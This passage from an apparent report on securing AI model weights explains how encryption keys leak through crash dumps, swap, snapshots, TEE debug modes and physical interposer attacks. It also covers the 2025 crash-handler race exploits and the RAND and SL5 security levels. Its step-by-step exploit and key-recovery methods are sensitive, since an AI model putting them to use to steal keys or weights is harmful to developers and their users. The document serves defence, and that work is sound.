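Most of the copies described so far are deliberate, made when someone exports, imports or backs up a key. A computer can also copy a key without anyone intending it. After a KMS releases a data key, the key sits in ordinary memory while software uses it, and operating systems sometimes write memory to disk.

### From a fault to a stored file

Suppose that a Linux server receives a data key at 9:00 on 3 March and crashes at 9:04, while it is still decrypting the weights. The key can then reach a disk as follows:

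1. A fault, such as an attempt to read memory outside the program's own, makes the operating system stop the program.
2. Linux copies the program's memory into a crash dump, or core dump in Linux terms. The data key is in that memory, so it is also in the dump.
3. A program called a *crash handler* saves the dump in a fixed folder.
4. A crash-reporting tool uploads the dump to a central system, where engineers look for the cause of the fault.
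5. The central system keeps the dump for 90 days, and its backups may last longer.

The server restarts at 9:05 and requests the key again. The release log has two entries for that morning, both accurate and both for legitimate requests. But until 1 June, anyone with access to the crash-reporting system can copy the data key from the dump and decrypt the weights without contacting the KMS. Microsoft suspected in 2023 that its stolen signing key had left production in a crash dump, but never found a dump containing the key.

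The dump may also contain the weights. The Linux man-pages project's manual describes a setting that controls which types of memory go into a dump. The default includes the memory a program allocates for its own data, where decrypted weights normally go. A thief with a complete dump of that memory needs neither the key nor the encrypted files. Such a dump could be as large as the model, so it would be slow to upload and easy to notice. A size limit would cut off most of the weights, but a 32-byte key can fit under any practical limit.

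NVIDIA's CUDA software can also dump a GPU's memory when a program running on it fails, if an engineer has turned this feature on. The weights are in GPU memory whenever the model is running, so a full GPU dump may contain them in readable form. If a developer divides a 2 TB model among 16 GPUs, each dump could contain about 125 GB of it, and a thief would need all 16 dumps to get the whole model. CUDA also offers a lighter dump that leaves out the memory contents.

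### Swap files, hibernation and snapshots

A computer can copy the contents of its memory to disk even when nothing has gone wrong. An operating system that runs short of memory moves some of the data in it to a *swap file* on disk. A computer that *hibernates* saves its memory to disk before it powers off. Cloud operators can take a *snapshot* of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on shared hardware, and a snapshot can include the machine's memory as well as its disk.

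A program can ask the operating system to leave a key out of crash dumps. It can also lock the key in physical memory so that the system doesn't move it to the swap file. Neither request covers every type of copy:

| Copy on disk | Trigger | Effect of excluding the key from dumps | Effect of locking the key in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash dump | A program fails | Keeps the key out | None |
| Swap file | Memory runs short | None | Keeps the key out |
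| Hibernation file | The computer saves its state and powers off | None | None |
| Snapshot with memory | An operator saves a running virtual machine | None | None |

Servers rarely hibernate, so snapshots are the greater concern. The operator takes them from outside the virtual machine, and the program inside may get no warning and no chance to erase its keys.

A snapshot also makes the release log harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer takes a snapshot of a server that still has the data key in memory, then starts ten more servers from that snapshot to save loading time. The KMS has logged one release, but eleven servers now have the key.

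### Keeping the key out of dumps

On Linux, a program can exclude part of its memory from dumps with a flag called MADV_DONTDUMP (Linux man-pages, *core(5)*). The flag works on whole pages of memory, usually 4,096 bytes each. A mailing-list post, *WIPEONFORK in Linux 4.14*, points out that programmers therefore can't use the normal method of allocating memory for secrets. They have to write their own memory manager or give every secret a full page. The post warns that mistakes in such a memory manager are probably much more likely than a secret ending up in a dump.

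That may be a good reason for most programs not to do this. But a program that loads model weights has only one or a few data keys, so it can give each key its own page. This wastes about 4 KB per key and needs little extra code.

Bitcoin Core, a program that holds the private keys to its users' bitcoins, has its own memory manager for secrets. According to *lockedpool*, a proposed change to its code, the manager locked secrets in memory to keep them out of the swap file on both Linux and FreeBSD, but at first excluded them from dumps only on Linux. The change added the exclusion on FreeBSD. The code records whether the locking succeeded but doesn't check whether the exclusion request on Linux did, so if that request failed, the program would continue as if the secret were protected. Weimer (2017), in *mm,fork,security*, similarly warned Linux developers that a kernel that ignored the exclusion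 flag could write secrets to disk.

A successful request to exclude memory from a crash dump protects only the copy of the key stored there. A data key from AWS arrives as text over an encrypted connection, and several pieces of software handle it before the cipher does. Each may leave another copy in memory that the dump still includes. The dump also records the registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. During AES decryption, these can include parts of the expanded key, and two consecutive 16-byte parts are enough to calculate a complete 256-bit key.

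A developer can avoid these gaps by turning dumps off. Debian's edition of the Linux manual lists several ways to do this, including a size limit of zero and a kernel built without support for dumps. Linux doesn't enforce the size limit when it passes a dump to a crash handler, so in that case the limit works only if the handler applies it.

Without crash dumps, engineers lose much of their evidence about faults they cannot reproduce. A compromise is to put the key in a small separate program with dumps turned off and leave dumps on for the rest of the server. This protects the key but not the decrypted weights, which the rest of the server needs to run the model.

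### Erasing the key after use

A model server can also erase its data key once it has decrypted the weights. If decryption takes 400 seconds, the server then runs for 30 days, and a crash is equally likely at any moment, about one crash in 6,500 would capture the key. The real share would be higher, because a server is probably more likely to crash while loading a model than while running it, but erasing the key still keeps it out of memory for nearly all of the time the server runs.

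A program can fail to erase a key even when its source code includes a step to erase it. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, remove steps that don't affect the program's result, and these can include overwriting memory that the program never reads again. To prevent this, programmers have to use special functions that the compiler will not remove. In a language such as Python, the program may also have made copies of the key that the programmer cannot reach.

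A service that uses its key constantly gets little benefit from erasing it. Microsoft's signing system, for example, needed its key to sign each new login token.

### Why scanners miss random keys

*Redaction* means removing secrets from a dump before anyone moves it to a less protected system. Redaction software first has to find the secrets.

Private keys for signing or for websites are fairly easy to find. They often start with a recognisable line of text, such as "BEGIN OPENSSH PRIVATE KEY". In the compact binary format, an RSA private key has a fixed sequence of markers and numbers that a scanner can search for. The scanner can also search for the public half of the key, which the private key file contains.

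A data key is 32 random bytes with no label, and any 32 bytes could be a valid key. A scanner that searched for random-looking data would produce a very large number of false alarms, because compressed files and encrypted weights also look random, and a server that is loading a model may have many gigabytes of encrypted weights in memory.

AES makes the search easier once a program starts using the key. The cipher expands a 32-byte key into 240 bytes, and programs usually keep the expanded version in memory to save time. Divide those 240 bytes into 60 words of four bytes each, $w_0$ to $w_{59}$. The first eight words are the key itself. The cipher calculates each later word from two earlier ones:

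$w_i = w_{i-8} \oplus g_i(w_{i-1})$.

The symbol $\oplus$ means that each bit of the result is 1 only if the two input bits differ. The function $g_i$ leaves its input unchanged for 39 of the 52 calculated words and scrambles it in a fixed, public way for the other 13.

A scanner can therefore find the key without knowing anything about it:

1. It takes the first 240 bytes of the dump and treats them as an expanded key.
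2. It calculates what each of the last 52 words should be and counts the bits that differ.
3. If few or no bits differ, it reports a key.
4. It moves forward one byte and repeats the test.

The 52 words contain 1,664 bits, so the probability that random data would pass a test that allows no errors is $2^{-1664}$. This is too low for such false alarms to matter in practice.

This method has been public since 2008. In the original tests, it found the keys of five disk encryption products in memory images, including keys used by closed-source programs that nobody had reverse-engineered. Those images came from computers whose power had been cut briefly, which can change some bits, so the scanner allowed for errors. A crash dump is easier to search because it has no such damage.

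A thief who has also copied the encrypted weights can instead try the bytes at every position in the dump as a key and check whether the start of a weight file decrypts to something sensible. If keys start at multiples of four bytes, a 1 GB dump has about 268 million positions to try. A computer that tests ten million per second would finish in about 27 seconds.

The developer can run the same search first. For each data key in use, it can give the scanner a short piece of known text encrypted under that key. The scanner tries the bytes at each position as the key until the text decrypts correctly, so it doesn't need a copy of the key. Ordinary secret scanners can't do this because they don't have the encrypted samples.

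Both methods can still miss a key. A search for the expanded key misses it if the program crashed before using the key, or if the cipher doesn't expand its keys in this way, as with ChaCha20. Trial decryption misses a key that exists only as encoded text, unless the scanner decodes it first. A clean scan makes a dump less likely to contain a key, but the developer should still store and delete the dump as if it contained one.

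### The race between crash and handler

If a dump contains secrets, their safety depends on who can read the file. In May 2025, the security company Qualys disclosed flaws in two widely used Linux crash handlers that let ordinary users read dumps meant only for administrators. Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025) identifies the flaws as CVE-2025-5054, in Ubuntu's handler Apport, and CVE-2025-4598, in systemd-coredump, the default handler on Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 9.

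Both flaws involve programs that run with extra privileges even when an ordinary user starts them. One example is unix_chkpwd, which checks passwords and therefore loads the system's password hashes, scrambled versions of the passwords that ordinary users may not read. If such a program crashes, the handler must not give the user its dump. To decide who can read a dump, the handler looks up the crashed program by its process number. An attacker can exploit the delay before that lookup:

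1. The attacker starts unix_chkpwd, waits until it has loaded the hashes, and pauses it.
2. Linux reuses process numbers after about four million, so the attacker creates processes until the next number is just below that of unix_chkpwd. On Qualys' test machines, going through the numbers took between one and four minutes.
3. The attacker crashes unix_chkpwd. Linux starts the handler and begins sending it the dump.
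4. The attacker kills the crashed program and creates a few harmless processes until one receives its number.
5. The handler looks up the number, finds the harmless process and gives the attacker access to the dump.

The attacker has to replace the process before the handler looks it up. Qualys always won this race against Apport, which is written in Python and starts slowly. Systemd-coredump starts faster, so Qualys delayed it by running unix_chkpwd with an argument of about 128,000 characters, which the handler had to read before checking the program's privileges.

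With Apport, the replacement process also had to be in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine. Apport then forwarded the dump into that container. Qualys recovered password hashes from Ubuntu 24.04 and from Fedora 40 and 41.

Qualys also found an easier attack on systemd-coredump that needs no race. Some services start with administrator rights and then switch to the account of the user they are serving, but their memory may still contain secrets from before the switch. Linux marks these processes with a flag, but systemd-coredump did not check it, so a user could crash such a process and read its dump. Qualys used these dumps to obtain password hashes and half of the private SSH key that a server uses to prove its identity.

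The severity of the flaws is disputed. Galland (2025), writing for Ubuntu's publisher Canonical in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*, scores both at 4.7 out of 10 and considers the real-world impact limited because the demonstrated attack leaks only hashed passwords. In *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump*, the security researcher Solar Designer (2025) argued that the systemd-coredump flaw could reasonably score as high as 7.1, because a finished exploit works reliably on many systems and produces hashes within seconds. The higher score seems better supported, given the easier attack on services.

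The direct danger to an AI developer is smaller. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the server, and these attacks target privileged programs, which excludes a model server that runs under an ordinary account from the start. A model server that fetches its data key as an administrator and then switches to a less privileged account would be exposed if the attacker controlled that account.

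These handlers' history is a stronger reason not to rely on file permissions alone. Qualys lists four earlier Apport flaws, reported between 2015 and 2021, that attackers could exploit with the same trick of replacing a process. Until December 2022, systemd-coredump let users read the dumps of privileged programs without having to win a race. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Linux Vulnerabilities Expose Password Hashes via Core Dumps*, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo blamed engineers for putting old debugging tools into modern production systems without redesigning them.

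Linux developers addressed the underlying problem by giving crash handlers a reference to the crashed process that stays valid even if its process number is reused. The fixes reached users at very different times. Canonical had updates for Ubuntu 16.04 to 25.04 by 30 May 2025, the day after the disclosure. SUSE was still issuing one in February 2026, according to LinuxSecurity's *SUSE Linux Core Systemd Important Security Patch 2025-20302-2 CVE-2025-4600* (2026). Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:18153* (2026), which covers RHEL 10, is dated 19 May 2026, 355 days after the disclosure.

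### A related flaw in 2026

In May 2026, Qualys disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel involving the same flag that systemd-coredump had failed to check. Besides controlling access to dumps, the flag stops an ordinary user from inspecting a process that used to have more privileges. Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) explains that an exiting process releases its memory slightly before it closes its files. In between, the kernel did not check the flag.

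A flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46333, let an attacker take over a privileged program's open file by killing the program just after it had switched to the attacker's account. Qualys used this to read a server's complete private SSH keys on Debian 13 and on Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. The flaw had been in the kernel since November 2016. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, published a fix three days after Qualys reported it.

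The attack exposes files, not memory, so turning off dumps doesn't prevent it. A program that reads a data key from a file should close the file before giving up its privileges.

### CircleCI's keys

An intruder with enough access to a server can take keys from memory without waiting for a crash. CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests other companies' software, encrypted the passwords, tokens and keys it stored for customers. In December 2022, an intruder copied some of this data and took the encryption keys from a running process.

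According to CircleCI, malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December and stole the cookie for a session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could reach those systems. The intruder explored them on 19 December and copied data on 22 December.

CircleCI found no fault in a key store, and the intruder didn't need one because the process had to hold the keys in memory to do its work. Encrypting the stored data therefore did not protect it from someone who could read both the data and that memory. If a KMS had released those keys, its log could have shown only ordinary releases to an approved service.

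CircleCI learned of the problem on 29 December, a week after the copying, when a customer reported suspicious activity involving a login token for GitHub, a site that hosts software code. The company had identified the intruder's route by 4 January 2023 and told all customers to replace any secrets they had stored with it. Fewer than five customers reported unauthorised access to other systems. CircleCI could not check this itself, because anyone using the stolen secrets would do so on systems it didn't control.

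CircleCI's customers could at least make their stolen tokens useless by replacing them, which an AI developer cannot do with a stolen data key.

### What a TEE changes

The processor encrypts a TEE's memory, so a host administrator who takes a dump or snapshot gets only ciphertext. A TEE might not have stopped CircleCI's intruder, who had an engineer's privileges. If those privileges had included logging in to the system inside the TEE, the intruder could have read the memory from there.

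Software inside the TEE can still write its own memory dump. A confidential virtual machine usually runs a complete operating system, with its own crash handler and possibly a swap file, but the host provides the disk. If a program inside crashes, that operating system can read the program's memory normally and save it to the disk. Unless it encrypts what it saves, the host's operator can then read the key, even though the TEE has worked as designed.

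AWS's Nitro Enclaves reduce this danger because they have no permanent storage and no network connection of their own. A dump inside one disappears when the enclave stops, unless the software first sends it out through the host, as a crash-reporting tool might.

A developer can build a software image with dumps, swap and crash reporting turned off, and make key release conditional on that image's measurement. The measurement doesn't cover settings changed after the system starts, so the image also has to leave out any way to log in and turn dumps back on.

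## Debugging environments and debug modes of protected hardware

Only people who can log in to a production server can read a crash dump that stays there, but engineers usually copy the dump to a *debugging environment*, the systems where they examine crash dumps and faulty programs. Any key in the dump then has only that environment's protection. A TEE blocks debuggers, so manufacturers provide a *debug mode* that allows them. If a KMS releases a data key to a TEE in this mode, the machine's operator may be able to read the key.

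### Why dumps leave production

To find the cause of a crash, an engineer needs the dump, the program's source code and a file of symbols, which links memory addresses to function names. Companies keep the source code and symbols on development systems and avoid installing them on production servers, where they would help an intruder. Moving the dump to a development system is therefore easier than setting up the debugging tools on the production server.

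The engineer who understands the failing code may also lack access to production. If the fault is in a driver or a GPU, the dump may even go to the supplier.

Suppose that 12 people can log in to production and 400 can log in to the debugging environment, and that each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that an intruder gets into at least one account is 1.2% for production and 33% for the debugging environment. The real gap is probably wider, because people in a debugging environment often read email and browse the web on the same machines.

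Access records also tend to be worse in debugging environments. Engineers routinely open files there, so a company may not log each access, or may soon delete the logs. If it later finds a key in an old dump, it cannot tell who read the file. Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key from a debugging environment, but no longer had the logs to confirm it.

### Examining dumps inside production

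A developer can instead put a few analysis machines inside the production network, with the source code and symbols but no email, web browsing or outgoing connections. Engineers log in remotely and leave the dump where it is. For many faults they need only a *stack trace*, the list of functions running when the program crashed. A program can extract this automatically, so nobody has to open the rest of the memory.

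The developer should also delete dumps quickly to limit what a new intruder can find. A group of servers that produces two dumps a day has 180 on file if the developer keeps them for 90 days, but 14 if it keeps them for a week. Quick deletion does not help against an intruder who already has access and copies each dump as it arrives.

Access records are more reliable if opening a dump requires a key. The crash handler can encrypt each dump before saving it, using a fresh key that only the KMS can unwrap. The KMS then logs a request whenever someone opens a dump. If the developer discovers in June that a dump from March contained a data key, this log identifies the people who could have copied the data key. If nobody opened the dump, the data key probably did not escape through it.

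Developers can reproduce some faults without production data. They can fill a test model with random numbers, encrypt it under a throwaway key and try to trigger the crash on a development machine. This works for a fault that depends on the size of the model, but may fail for one that depends on the values of the weights.

### What debug modes expose

The same test model is useful for debugging inside a TEE, because debug modes are safe only with data that nobody needs to protect. What they expose differs between products:

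| Technology | What debug mode exposes | How attestation reports it | Does checking the code measurement catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, which protects part of a program | The protected memory, which a debugger can read and change | A separate debug attribute | No |
| Intel TDX, which protects a virtual machine | Private memory and processor state, to the host | A separate debug attribute | No |
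| AMD SEV-SNP, which protects a virtual machine | Memory, which the host can ask AMD's firmware to decrypt | A debug flag in the guest policy | No |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Console output | Measurements that are all zeros | Yes, if the policy requires the approved values |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | Work on the GPU, with security protections off | A separate debug status, and failed attestation | Developers should not rely on it |

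The most detailed description for TDX is *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. It lists the measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents and the debug attribute as separate *claims*, or statements in the attestation result. The same program therefore has the same measurement whether or not debug mode lets the host read its memory.

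The draft also has claims for confidential virtual machines on Azure that cover debugging of the boot process, the operating system's kernel and the hypervisor. A release policy needs to check these claims too, because a virtual machine could have TDX debugging off and kernel debugging on.

On AMD's SEV-SNP, the customer's *guest policy* sets what the host may do to the virtual machine. Docs.rs' *Struct SnpPolicy*, which documents a programming library based on AMD's specification, lists a debug flag in this policy. According to IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), the attestation report includes the guest policy. The flag shows that the host is allowed to debug the virtual machine, not that it has.

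AWS makes the mistake harder to make. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave started in debug mode, or with its console attached, produces an attestation document in which every measurement is zero. A policy that requires the approved program's measurement will therefore reject that document, even if the policy doesn't check for debug mode separately.

A developer that runs its own KMS has to write this check itself. An engineer might add the all-zero value to the list of approved measurements during testing and forget to remove it. The KMS would then accept any program in a debug enclave, because all debug enclaves have the same measurements. Containment Chamber's *Enclave Operations*, the manual for one program that runs in Nitro Enclaves, describes a startup script that blocks debug mode if a setting marks the system as production. This prevents accidental use of debug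 mode, but an intruder who controls the host could presumably change the setting.

### NVIDIA's developer mode

NVIDIA's H100 GPU has three modes: confidential computing on, confidential computing off, and a developer mode called CC-DevTools. Developer mode follows the same steps as the fully protected mode so that engineers can measure performance realistically, but it disables the security protections. The host's hypervisor selects the mode, so when a model developer runs its model on someone else's machine, the choice belongs to the host's operator, the party the developer trusts least.

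In the fully protected mode, the GPU's driver blocks work until the attestation software or a user marks the GPU as ready. In developer mode, the GPU is marked as ready from the start, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). A program that skips attestation will therefore run normally on an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA tells users to attest the GPU first, because attestation detects developer mode and fails.

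A developer gets this protection only if its KMS acts on the failure. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the overall result, the comparison of measurements and the debug status separately. According to NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, customers can write their own policies over the individual claims. A policy that reads only the measurement comparison does not explicitly check the debug status.

Larger servers require more checks. One configuration in the 2025 release notes gives a single virtual machine eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* also includes a debug status for each switch. A policy for this configuration should therefore check the debug status of 13 devices, including the processor.

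Users can also turn on developer mode by accident. In *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user noted that the example in NVIDIA's deployment guide selected developer mode. The reply was that the user could choose the "on" mode for full encryption. Anyone who copied the example would have had a GPU that behaved much like a protected one but lacked full encryption.

Developer tools can also produce dumps. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2024), the tools for confidential H100s included GPU crash dumps, which can contain readable weights. They did not include interactive debugging.

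### A release policy without a debug check

Suppose a developer runs a model in a TDX virtual machine on a customer's server. The developer's KMS releases the data key if the attestation has a valid signature, a fresh random number and the approved code measurement, but it does not check the debug attribute.

The customer's administrator wants the weights, and starts the developer's own program with debugging turned on. The measurement in this comparison is the one in Kostal and colleagues' sample attestation result, shortened to its first eight characters:

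| Claim | Normal start | Debug start | Does the KMS check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Yes |
| Random number | Fresh | Fresh | Yes |
| Measurement of initial contents | 75f3acc2 | 75f3acc2 | Yes |
| Debug attribute | False | True | No |

The theft then takes five steps:

1. The program creates a key pair and sends the KMS its public key, the attestation and the wrapped data key.
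2. The KMS finds that all three checks pass. It unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back.
3. The KMS logs a release to the approved program.
4. The program decrypts the data key in its private memory. Debug mode lets the host read that memory, so the administrator copies the 32 bytes.
5. The administrator shuts down the virtual machine and decrypts the weights on another computer.

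The key is exposed slightly before the fourth step. The host relays the encrypted reply from the KMS and can already read the program's private key, so the administrator could decrypt the reply without waiting for the program.

The log entry is accurate, because the KMS did release the key to the approved program. If the KMS records only the measurement, an auditor cannot distinguish this release from a normal one. If it records the full attestation, the auditor can search for entries in which the debug attribute was true. If it records only the policy version, the auditor can see that the policy had no debug check, but then has to suspect every release under that version.

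The fix is to add a condition that requires the debug attribute to be false. If the condition instead denies the key when the attribute is true, a request may succeed when the attribute is missing, for example because someone misspelt its name in the policy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt model weights, they can probably be decrypted outside the TEE too. One reason, shown in the example, is that once the host can read the data key, the TEE no longer restricts where anyone uses it. A policy that accepts AWS's all-zero measurements is worse, because the attacker can write a program that outputs the key.

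A program can also have its own debugging features, such as a detailed log of its memory contents, which the hardware's debug attribute does not cover. A test version with these features has a different measurement from the production version, so the KMS rejects it unless someone has approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to remove a retired enclave's permission to decrypt, especially if it had a security flaw, because an attacker could otherwise start the old version again.

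### A flaw that turned on debugging after attestation

Until early 2026, a TDX virtual machine could pass a correct debug check and still end up in debug mode. Google reviewed TDX with Intel's help during 2025. The team's paper, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), reports a vulnerability that let the host take complete control of a protected virtual machine.

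The flaw, CVE-2025-30513, was in *live migration*, which moves a running virtual machine to another physical server. This and another new feature had added 34,862 lines of code to TDX's firmware. According to SecurityWeek, the host could change the virtual machine from "migratable" to "debug" after the firmware checked the machine's attributes but before the firmware used them.

The host could then read everything in the virtual machine's memory. CRN's *Intel* quotes the researchers as saying that a host could do this after the virtual machine completed attestation. The KMS would have received a genuine attestation with debugging off, released the key and logged the release correctly. Kostal and colleagues' draft acknowledges that any attestation result describes the system only as it was when it produced the evidence.

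Intel (2026) published a high-severity advisory on 10 February and released firmware updates to fix the flaw. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against its customers.

An update protects a developer only if the KMS refuses machines that lack it. TDX attestations include the firmware's security version, and a verifier can compare that version with Intel's list of known problems. In Kostal and colleagues' sample result, the verifier rates the Intel hardware "OutOfDate" and lists two security advisories, yet its overall verdict is "affirming". The sample is only an illustration, but a KMS that checks only the overall verdict would release a key to that machine.

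### How TEE.fail extracted attestation keys

TEE.fail, the attack that Chuang and colleagues used to forge attestations, needs neither debug mode nor a firmware flaw. The team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, published it in October 2025. The attacker opens a server and puts a device called an *interposer* between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the current type in servers. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000.

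A processor with a TEE encrypts data before sending it to memory, so the interposer records only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address under the same key produces the same ciphertext each time. An attacker can therefore watch one address and notice when a value returns. By getting the processor to write known values there, the attacker can learn which ciphertext stands for which value.

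This is dangerous for digital signatures. Intel signs attestations with a method called ECDSA, which uses a new secret number $t$ for each signature. Write $x$ for the private key, $h$ for the hash of the message and $n$ for a large public number. A signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, where

$s = t^{-1}(h + rx) \bmod n$.

Everyone can see $r$, $s$ and $h$. Someone who also learns $t$, for example by recognising it in memory traffic, can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

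$x = r^{-1}(st - h) \bmod n$.

As a toy example, let $n = 17$, $h = 7$, $r = 4$, $s = 9$ and $t = 3$. Then $st - h$ is 20, which leaves 3 after division by 17. Dividing by 4 modulo 17 means multiplying by 13, because $4 \times 13$ leaves 1. Multiplying 3 by 13 gives 39, which leaves 5, so the private key is 5. An attacker who knows all of $t$ needs only one signature to compute the key.

The team extracted attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX. HEAL Security reports that these included *provisioning certification keys*, which certify the keys that sign individual attestations. The team could use these keys to forge attestations for any SGX or TDX program. The team also recovered cryptographic keys from virtual machines under AMD's SEV-SNP, including the newest version, which has an extra defence against this type of attack.

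Chuang and colleagues defeated the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs without needing to extract a key from them. A confidential GPU depends on a protected virtual machine on the processor, so a forged Intel attestation undermines the guarantee for both.

### The manufacturers' response

SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories. Both companies treat physical attacks on the connection to memory as outside the scope of their TEEs' protection. Memory encryption is built into the processor, so a software update cannot simply replace it with a method that hides repeated values.

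This position is reasonable for a customer who fears a hacked cloud server, since a remote hacker cannot install an interposer. It is much less reasonable for AI developers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list deployment on a customer's own premises as one use for TEEs, and there the suspected thief has physical access to the hardware. They also note that RAND's 2024 report requires TEEs with protection against physical attacks for models that must withstand well-resourced state attackers. After TEE.fail, Intel's and AMD's affected processors do not meet that requirement on their own.

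The attacker may not need to touch the developer's servers. If the KMS accepts an attestation from any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can forge one using a key from a second-hand server they bought.

### Why an extracted key's signature looks genuine

To check a signature, a verifier puts the message, the signature and the public key into a formula that returns "valid" or "invalid". None of these inputs shows where the signature was calculated, so a thief's laptop that uses the same private key as Intel's hardware produces equally valid signatures.

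Intel's certificate doesn't help either, because it confirms that the key belongs to a genuine machine, which is still true after someone copies the key. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes the attestation key as certifying that a machine runs up-to-date software and cannot expose what is inside its enclave. A thief with the key can sign the same statement about an unprotected computer and choose its contents, including a debug attribute of "false" and a current software version.

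Intel can revoke a key that it knows someone has extracted, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject it. But the original machine keeps working normally after the attack, so Intel may have no reason to investigate.

A KMS can narrow the problem by checking which machine an attestation comes from. The claims in Kostal and colleagues' draft include an identifier for the physical machine, so a developer that uses 500 servers could have the KMS accept only those. If the verifier also confirms that each identifier belongs with the key that signed the attestation, a key from a second-hand server no longer works, and the attacker has to extract a key from one of the 500. That is a real obstacle if the servers are in a guarded data centre, but not if the attacker is a customer with some of them in its own building.

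## Preventing, detecting and repairing an escaped key

A developer can replace a copied key but cannot take back encrypted files the thief already has. Prevention therefore matters more for model weights than for most secrets, and it starts when the developer creates the key.

### Proof that a key began in hardware

If an HSM generates a wrapping key and immediately marks it non-exportable, nobody can have copied it through a permitted export. The developer's engineers can read these settings from the HSM, but an outside auditor who receives them in a spreadsheet has to trust whoever filled it in.

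Some HSMs can sign a statement about a key, much as a TEE signs an attestation:

1. The manufacturer puts a signing key in each HSM and issues a certificate for it.
2. The HSM generates the wrapping key and records its attributes.
3. On request, the HSM signs a list of those attributes, including whether the key has ever been extractable.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

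The auditor must also confirm that the statement is about the key that protects the model. A statement about a login-signing key can include its public half, but a symmetric wrapping key has none, so HSMs often identify it by a *check value*. To compute this value, the HSM encrypts a block of zeros under the key and takes the first three bytes of the result.

A three-byte check value can take about 16.8 million values, which is enough to catch an accidental mix-up. But a dishonest developer could generate keys in software until one had the same check value as the key in the HSM. At ten million tries per second, this would take about two seconds on average. The developer could then show the auditor the HSM's statement while using the software key, which it could copy freely. A 16-byte check value would make the search impractical.

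Even a sound statement doesn't cover backups that another HSM can open, so the auditor has to ask about those separately. It also covers only the wrapping key. The machine that first encrypted the weights held the data key in ordinary memory, and the HSM has no record of what happened to that key there.

### A separate data key for each copy

A developer that keeps 20 copies of a model can encrypt them all with one data key or give each copy its own. The weights are the same in every copy, so a thief needs to decrypt only one. Separate keys still help because the thief has to get both a key and the copy it decrypts.

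Suppose each of 20 sites has a 2% chance per year of leaking its data key and a separate 2% chance of leaking its encrypted files. If the sites share a key, a key leaked from one site opens files leaked from any other, and the chance per year that a thief gets both a key and files it opens is 11%. With separate keys, it is 0.8%.

This assumes that the two leaks are independent, but often they will not be, because an intruder in a server can usually reach its storage too. If half of the key leaks also expose the files at the same site, the figures become 21% with a shared key and 18% with separate keys. Separate keys are then mainly useful after a leak, because the developer can tell which site the key came from and has to re-encrypt only one copy instead of 20.

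### What RAND asks for

The most widely used benchmark for protecting weights is a scale of five security levels from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, including staff from frontier AI companies. The levels are a non-binding tool for judging which attackers a developer could probably stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it asks for on the encryption of weights |
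|---|---|
| SL2 | 256-bit encryption, with every key in a key management system and authentication before decryption |
| SL3 | Dedicated devices for weights and keys, which run no less secure applications and serve no other organisation |
| SL4 | A key that a TEE generates and that exists only inside the TEE, with protection against physical attack |
| SL5 | An "irrecoverable key policy" that bars alternative access and key retrieval systems |

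An SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. An ordinary KMS outside the TEE doesn't satisfy SL4's rule on keys. The developer could instead put the KMS inside a TEE, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss, or have each TEE encrypt its own stored copy of the weights.

SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. A ban on key retrieval systems would seem to rule out recovery shares, so a developer that lost the key would lose that copy of the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and recommended developing devices similar to HSMs but specialised for machine learning. If such a device could run the model internally and output only the results, the data key would no longer have to enter a server's memory.

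The experts agreed much less about these two levels than about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that TEEs were the right next step. RAND noted that TEEs on GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks, and TEE.fail has since shown that attackers can extract keys from processors' TEEs with cheap equipment.

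### The SL5 draft and NIST's draft

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turn the highest of these levels into detailed controls. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their preliminary draft is dated March 2026 and appeared more widely in May. Four of its controls bear on escaped keys:

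- Each AI chip that handles the most sensitive weights has its own hardware key store, which the host machine cannot read.
- Sensitive commands, especially those that involve weights or the keys protecting them, need approval from two people.
- The network connection out of the area that holds the weights has a physical speed limit.
- The developer checks attestations continuously and logs the results in a form that reveals tampering.

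The key store would address the weakest point in today's designs by never giving the host access to the key. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally. Two-person approval would stop a lone administrator from editing a key policy or downloading an HSM's recovery file.

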